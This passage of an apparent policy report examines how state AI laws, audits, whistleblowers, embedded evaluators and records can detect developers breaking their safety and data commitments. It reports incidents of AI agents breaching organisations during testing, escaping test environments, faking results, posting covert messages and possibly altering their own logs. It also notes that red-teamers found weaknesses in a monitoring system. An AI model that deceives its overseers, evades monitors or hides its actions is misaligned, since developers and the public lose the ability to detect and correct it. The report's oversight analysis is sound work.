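Illinois's law requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, he argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

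A large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers frameworks, reports on new models and misleading statements. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section.

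In the example, the auditor would see that the framework commits the developer to testing before release and would ask for the results. The audit report would have to describe the missing tests as a material deviation, give the developer's explanation and recommend improvements. It would also have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, which names everyone involved and explains how they did the work. Such an audit would be better than OCR's desk audits, which covered at most eight requirements and often had no consequences.

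The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a high-level summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

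The law is less clear about whether these officials can read the whole report. One provision gives them access on request, but "with redactions". Another exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, which implies they may have some. This could matter because the redacted passages are likely to include the technical details an attorney general would need to prove a violation. Illinois could settle the question by amending the law to give the state the full report in confidence.

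To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false readings. An auditor on a flat fee can lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. Illinois requires none of the Gujarat reforms, such as assigning auditors at random. With only a handful of large developers, each client would be worth a lot to its auditor, so the temptation to write a lenient report could be stronger than it was in Gujarat.

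The law doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations either. The attorney general can sue if the report shows that a developer broke its own framework, so a bad report carries more risk than one from OCR's second round of audits did. But if the attorney general doesn't act, the developer can publish a report showing the same deviation a year later.

### California registers auditors but doesn't require audits

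An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to get outside audits starting in 2030, which gave the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 sets criteria for a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

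California's rules on auditor independence are stricter than those in Illinois. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to affect its judgment. It can't review its own earlier work, or assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. However, the client still chooses its auditor, so the rules don't remove the auditor's wish to be hired again.

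Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But neither law requires a developer to get an audit (Mondaq). A developer might still want one because, under one of the laws, an audit can help reduce its liability for harm. This incentive resembles the credit that HHS must give for recognized security practices, and it has the same weakness because the least careful firms are the least likely to seek it.

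OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. The alliance has a point about timing, because an auditor can't easily certify good practice before experts agree on what it is. But Illinois will require audits from 2028 whether or not those standards are ready, and it has no registry of its own.

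California may go further. Days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of their deadlines forward by about a year and asked an expert group how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier companies.

### What a violation costs

A $1 million fine is large for a clinic but very small for a large AI developer. OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so it only approximates the yearly turnover on which an EU fine would depend.

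Suppose that releasing the untested model early brings the developer $50 million, though nobody outside the company could easily measure the actual gain. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection must exceed $50 million.

| Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion | Time to earn it | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | 0.005% | 26 minutes | No probability is high enough |
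| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.015% | 79 minutes | No probability is high enough |
| $600 million (3 percent of turnover) | 3% | 11 days | About 8% |

A developer certain it would be caught would still gain $49 million after paying one $1 million penalty. If all three states fined it for the same release, it would gain $47 million. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 8 percent.

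The EU figure is a maximum, though, and regulators often impose fines well below the maximum. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of it, the fine would be $60 million and the detection probability would have to exceed 83 percent. OCR's record suggests that such low fines are a real possibility, since few of its payments came near the legal limit.

California's maximum penalty was $10 million before legislators reduced it, according to the committee's analysis of SB 53. New York's limits were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times what they are now, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $10 million fine wouldn't have deterred a developer with $50 million to gain, but it could have deterred smaller violations. If a developer stood to gain $2 million, a $10 million fine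 would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 20 percent, while a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

The total also depends on how courts count violations. Under HHS rules, each day of a continuing violation counts separately. None of the three state laws has such a rule for breaking a framework, although New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate disclosure statement. If a court counted an untested model that stayed on the market for 200 days as 200 violations, the maximum would be $200 million in California. In New York or Illinois it would be $598 million, or almost 3 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, because every violation after the first can cost $3 million.

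A developer would argue that it skipped one set of tests and so committed one violation, and a court might agree. Legislators could avoid this dispute by counting each day the model is available without the promised safeguard as a separate violation. They could also make the penalty cap rise with the developer's revenue.

A developer that a court finds to have broken its own safety rules may lose customers as well as pay a fine, and the publicity could cost it far more than $1 million. This may be enough to deter a company whose business depends on a reputation for caution. It is a weaker deterrent for a company whose customers mostly care about price and performance, and it works only if someone discovers the violation.

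### Whether federal law will override the states

At the start of December 2026, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The state laws therefore stand for now. A federal statute could still override (preempt) them, and SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law preempts it.

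Several federal attempts to block state AI laws have failed or stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these steps is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law on their own.

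Federal officials can still discourage states from passing new laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill similar to SB 53 sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The Utah bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

The leading proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 discussion draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on disclosing risks, reporting incidents or undergoing outside audits. These are the main subjects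 of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

In November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set only a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The midterm elections have improved the prospects for such a bill. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto on its own.

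Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. His argument applies better to AI law in general than to these three laws, which use almost the same definitions and put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The main difference is that Illinois requires an audit, and a federal law could end that difference by requiring audits everywhere.

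Fiefia objects to the proposed three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress blocks new state rules, it should at least replace them with an enforceable federal duty. Otherwise developers would be back to voluntary promises on any subject the federal law leaves out.

### Developers that write their own standards

Supporters of the state laws accept that the laws are mild. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later, and the report treats it as a first step. (Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office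 that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument has some force. A law passed in 2023 that required a specific safety test might now be forcing companies to run a useless one. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers and criticize the weak ones. HHS had a similar reason to start gently in 2003.

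But a law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to test every model for biological risks before release, while another commits only to "consider appropriate testing". If both skip the tests, only the first has clearly broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to adopt the vaguer wording.

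A developer can also weaken a framework it has already published. All three state laws require it to post a material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. If a framework covered by SB 53 had included a pledge like the one Anthropic dropped, the company could have removed the pledge and published its reason. The attorney general could have acted only if the company had broken the pledge before removing it.

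Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation would prevent this, because the government has to approve each firm's rules. The state laws don't require this approval. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" may help a little, and the state's new office could define the phrase by regulation. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

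To approve frameworks, officials would need the expertise to judge them, and developers might delay useful changes while they waited for a decision. A less burdensome option would be to set minimum contents for a few well-understood risks, such as a commitment to complete tests for help with biological weapons before release, and let developers choose their methods. Legislators could also set a deadline for reviewing what they have learned from the disclosures. SB 53 already requires yearly recommendations on whether to update its definitions, but not on what a framework should contain.

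The case for starting with disclosure also depends on the quality of the evidence it produces. Developers write the risk summaries themselves and can redact what they publish. They don't have to report most near misses, and the states will publish only anonymized totals of the incidents they review. If a state receives few reports in the first years, it could mean that developers are careful, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that developers aren't reporting what they should. The Illinois audits could help distinguish between these explanations if the state extended them to incident reporting.

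## Detecting broken AI safety and data commitments

The new state laws let an attorney general fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the attorney general must first learn of the violation. When the developer in the earlier example skips its promised biological weapons tests, the staff who should have run them and the managers who set the release date know. Customers don't notice, because skipping the tests doesn't affect how well the model works for them.

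### What an outsider can check

Some commitments are much easier to check than this one. It depends mostly on who holds the evidence.

| Commitment | How visible a breach is | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Visible | A missing or altered document | Anyone who saved the old version |
| Test models before release | Partly visible | Test logs, dates and results | The developer; outside testers for their own part |
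| Secure the model weights | Hidden | Access logs, results of simulated attacks | The developer and its cloud provider |
| Limit internal use of a model | Hidden | Usage logs, permissions, staff messages | The developer |
| Not train on certain data, or delete it | Mostly hidden | Data inventories, training records, backups | The developer; sometimes a data supplier |

A journalist can detect some broken commitments without a regulator, by comparing two public documents. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy no longer contained the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one did define capability thresholds for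 the fourth level. The original promise had also covered the tests that would warn when a model was approaching those thresholds. Readers can compare the policies themselves, though they may disagree about how much the difference matters.

Outsiders can see what a developer publishes about its testing, and an outside tester can also confirm what it tested itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team got early access to an OpenAI product, later tested the released version and found two security flaws. If OpenAI had claimed that nobody had found any, the government could have contradicted it. But the team would have no way of knowing if OpenAI had planned a test and then dropped it.

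Outsiders can see almost nothing when a commitment concerns a model that the company uses only internally. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. It learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models were relevant to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the review and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Someone who had used only the company's public products would have had little basis for saying so.

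### How far the comparison with health data holds

A lost hospital laptop may expose the records of 10,000 identifiable patients, any of whom can complain, whereas a skipped AI safety test has no immediate victim and may never harm anyone. If someone used the model to build a weapon three years later, investigators would have to trace the weapon to the model and then to the missing test, and the developer could still argue that the model would have passed.

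This contrast, though, is between two kinds of duty that exist in both industries. A hospital that lets all its staff open every file is also skipping a precaution without its patients knowing. OCR found Cascade's missing risk analysis only because of a ransomware attack. And an AI company that leaks its customers' conversations has victims as easy to identify as those of a hospital that leaks patient records.

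Two differences do hold up, and one is the number of accidents. Large breaches gave OCR a reason to investigate more than 600 health organisations in 2024, so even a passive regulator regularly discovered firms that had neglected security. An AI regulator hopes to see no catastrophes, so it has failed if it waits for one before investigating.

Testing an AI model after its release doesn't show whether the developer tested it beforehand. An auditor who finds every patient's file open in June has found a violation that is still going on. But if a developer skips weapons tests before releasing a model in March, a regulator can and should run them in June, and the results will show only whether the model is dangerous. To show that the developer hadn't tested it by March, the regulator needs the developer's records or an account from a member of its staff.

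### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026, several AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked or entered real organisations' systems during testing. How these incidents became known gives some idea of how well developers monitor themselves.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told it about their attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day as outside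 reports by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research.

There had been earlier signs. In a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asks how the company overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The senator also quotes an OpenAI employee telling Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while." The letter appears to be the one that Richard Blumenthal, who brought the first HIPAA case as Connecticut's attorney general, sent on 9 September (midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*).

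On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident took at least three months to become public. The disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when every developer had a good reason to search its own logs.

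When an incident affected no outsiders, the public has depended entirely on the company to disclose it. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 includes an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the headings listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which nobody outside the company could have noticed. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even an honest company can report only what it has noticed, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers miss some serious events.

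Google has also voluntarily allowed some outside scrutiny of its internal agents. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from agents used inside the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

### Incident reports

Incident reports are the easiest way for a regulator to learn about such events, because the developer does the work. They also let a regulator see patterns across companies. By late July METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead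 or review investigations of the worst ones.

A reporting duty would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face any sooner. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI hadn't discovered this one. A reporting duty should therefore come with a duty to monitor, because developers that monitor less will find fewer incidents to report. Incident reports also wouldn't reveal skipped tests, which aren't incidents under the state laws.

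An investigation can also be too narrow to establish the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, compared the outside inquiry at OpenAI to an air crash investigation whose scope an aircraft manufacturer had limited. The article argues for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Legal powers help, but companies can still resist them. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

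### Whistleblowers

An employee could expose the skipped tests. SB 53 protects employees at frontier developers who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

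The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include the tester in the example. A salesperson who heard about the skipped tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people to whom employees can make protected reports also leaves out outside evaluators, who may be best able to judge whether a worry is justified.

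This gap became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

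Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, but other employees could reasonably conclude that they should say less to evaluators. Legislators could add accredited auditors to the list of people employees can safely report to, as long as the auditors have a duty to protect confidential material.

Whistleblowing has limits even when the law protects whistleblowers well. An employee has to know about the violation, recognize it as one and be willing to risk her career. If everybody at a company agrees that the safety tests were unnecessary, nobody will report that they were skipped.

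### Outside auditors and what they need to see

An auditor can look for broken commitments without waiting for someone to report them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a developer is following its own framework. This is the check needed in the example, and Illinois will require it from 2028.

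A reviewer's findings depend on her access. If she can only send questions to the finished model, she can learn how it behaves, but not whether anybody tested it in March. If she can read the risk report, she can judge its argument. In May 2026, METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited had a small sample and questions that weren't detailed enough (METR, 2026). She needs internal data to tell whether a well-argued report is also accurate. With such data, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report for August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

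*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors take progressively less for granted, until at level 4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither of these two levels is technically or organizationally feasible yet.

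So an auditor today can't rule out that a determined developer is deceiving her, but audits still make deception harder and riskier. Without an auditor, managers at the developer in the example only have to keep quiet about the skipped tests, whereas with one they have to invent results or alter logs, get several employees to go along with it, and keep the story consistent in interviews. More people could then expose them, and the penalty for a false statement is added to the penalty for skipping the tests.

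Audits also go out of date. A hospital's access controls may stay the same for a year, but a developer can change its model or the software around it within days. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw them automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring, and with extra reviews after each release or serious incident. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could gain from a larger market for audits. Those organisations also know better than most what companies refuse to show them.)

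### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". As late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

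The arrangements that emerged differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices | Whether models covertly subvert their developers' intentions | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Staff it can talk to | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Those OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
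| Publication | No prior approval; narrow redactions | Own conclusions; OpenAI may redact the evidence | Nothing public on internal-only models |

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to the original pledge. Six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR was the only evaluator with this status. Groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

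OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI (Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says no assessor can read staff's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

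Suppose an OpenAI employee wanted to tell Apollo about skipped tests. If OpenAI hadn't approved her as a contact, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive with her. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. An employee who wanted to stay anonymous would probably say nothing.

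thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission for enforcement, though the assessments may still turn up dangerous behaviour that OpenAI missed. OpenAI replies that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

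The most informative result so far comes from a METR review that began before Anthropic's embedded programme. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's own public report had understated this. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers cannot check much of what METR reported.

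Short visits can also produce useful findings. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses (METR). A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. These tests come closest to an auditor's attempt to open a patient's file from a receptionist's account, because the tester doesn't have to rely on the company's claim that the safeguard works.

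Six people can still review only part of a large developer's work. Suppose the developer carries out 200 training runs a year and omits a promised check in ten of them. If evaluators examine 20 runs chosen at random, they have about a 66 percent chance of catching at least one omission. If the developer omits the check only once, as in the example, their chance is 10 percent. A small team is therefore more likely to detect repeated omissions than a single one. The team should choose at least some of the runs it examines, because its chance of catching an omission may be zero if the developer chooses them all.

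### Records kept for inspection

An inspector can look for a single lapse more easily if the developer has to keep the right records. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give the documentation to the authorities on request. If a developer promised to test a model for weapons risks before release, a useful record would include the model version, the test date, the full results and the name of the person who approved the release. The inspector could then check in a few minutes whether the test came before the release.

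Records can be false, and a developer under investigation has a motive to create them after the fact. One precaution is for the developer to deposit a hash of its test results with a third party before each release. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the code. The third party doesn't see the results, so it can't leak them, and a developer that skipped the tests would have no genuine results to hash. A developer could still deposit a hash of results from a poor test, so someone has to read the file itself.

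Unlike hospitals, AI developers also face the risk that the systems they monitor could cover up their own misbehaviour. METR warned of this in October and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. If AI agents can change the logs of their own activity, a developer may unknowingly give an inspector false records.

### Was this text in the training data?

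Data commitments look easier to test, because a model's output sometimes reveals its training data. Suppose a developer promises a newspaper not to train on its articles. The newspaper's website logs may show a visit by the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Anthropic says that website operators can easily tell when its crawler has visited (Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*). But a visit doesn't prove that the developer used the articles for training, and the developer could have got copies elsewhere without visiting the site.

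Researchers have therefore developed *membership inference* tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. In the simplest version, the tester measures how well the model predicts each word, since a model tends to predict a text better if it was trained on it. But a model also predicts formulaic or widely quoted text well even when it wasn't trained on it, so the tester has to work out whether accurate predictions come from training or from the text being easy to predict.

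A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they barely beat guessing. Some earlier tests had succeeded because the texts known to be in the training data were older than the others, so the tests could tell the two groups apart by age.

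In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a method that requires much more computation. They trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn what difference the text made. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, on models far smaller than those of the leading developers.

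Such a test can mislead badly when used on individual texts. Suppose the newspaper checks 1,000 articles, of which the developer used 100. A test with an AUC of 0.7 might flag 18 of those 100 while wrongly flagging 45 (5 percent) of the other 900. More than two-thirds of the 63 flagged articles would be false alarms. The newspaper could do better by comparing the average score of all its articles with that of similar articles the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts, but it has to be sure that the two groups don't differ in some other way.

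Planting evidence in advance works better. The newspaper writes 1,000 random strings of characters, hides one in its articles and keeps the rest secret. If the model later assigns the planted string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* because the tester can calculate the rate of false alarms. It works only for data that the owner prepared before training, and only if the developer lets outsiders see the probabilities its model assigns. The developer may also filter random strings out of its training data.

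The most convincing sign that a model was trained on a text is that it reproduces a long passage of it word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorized a few famous books almost completely, but that the models hadn't memorized most of the books tested. A model that can't recite a text may still have been trained on it.

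None of these tests can show that a company has deleted a file. A copy on a backup drive doesn't affect any model's output, and a model trained before the deletion may keep what it learned from the file. Investigators need the company's records to settle these questions and most disputes about training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, a judge found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. That number came from evidence in the lawsuit, and questioning the model could not have produced it. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

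Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, can also show what managers knew and whether they ignored a promise. But someone first has to bring a case with enough evidence to survive dismissal. A weak test can help here, because a suspicious result may justify asking for the records even if it would never prove the violation. A regulator that can inspect records without a lawsuit wouldn't need the test.

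### Objections to letting outsiders in

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that redacting so much of METR's report made it harder to check, but argued that the full evidence was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but not a good reason to keep it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public how much the redactions matter. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 report on sabotage risk (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). In its early 2026 pilot, METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important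 to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions marked in the report.

Outsiders can also leak secrets or lose them to hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target. The risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's own machines and premises, as METR does at Anthropic. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but further reduce the already small supply of evaluators.

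There are already too few outside evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR has raised commitments of about $71 million and takes no payment from the AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Large consultancies could supply many more people, but they tend to have other business with the developers. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

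Scott Singer and colleagues also conclude, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, that California needs a stronger assessment ecosystem. Paying assessors from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would let non-profits grow and let new firms earn a living without pleasing the developers. Training competent assessors will take longer than raising the money, so regulators should first assign the existing ones to the companies with the most capable models.

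The last objection is that nobody knows how to do these evaluations well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that results from one setting are often poor predictors of how a model will behave in another. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said of testing more complex systems that "it's a mess." An auditor who certifies a model as safe based on such tests may give false assurance.

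An auditor can answer many useful questions without knowing whether a model is safe. These include whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them before the release, who saw the results, and whether anyone changed the framework the week of the release. Financial auditors routinely answer similar questions about dates, documents and decisions.

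## Enforcing AI companies' public promises on safety and data

Laws against deceiving the public are much older than SB 53, and they apply to AI companies as they do to any other business. A developer that tells customers it tests every model before release, but skips the weapons tests it promised, has made a false statement and may have broken these laws. They also cover developers too small for SB 53's penalties and promises about customers' data, which SB 53 mostly does not address.

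### What the enforcer must prove

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, much as state consumer protection laws do. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things to establish deception:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
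3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.
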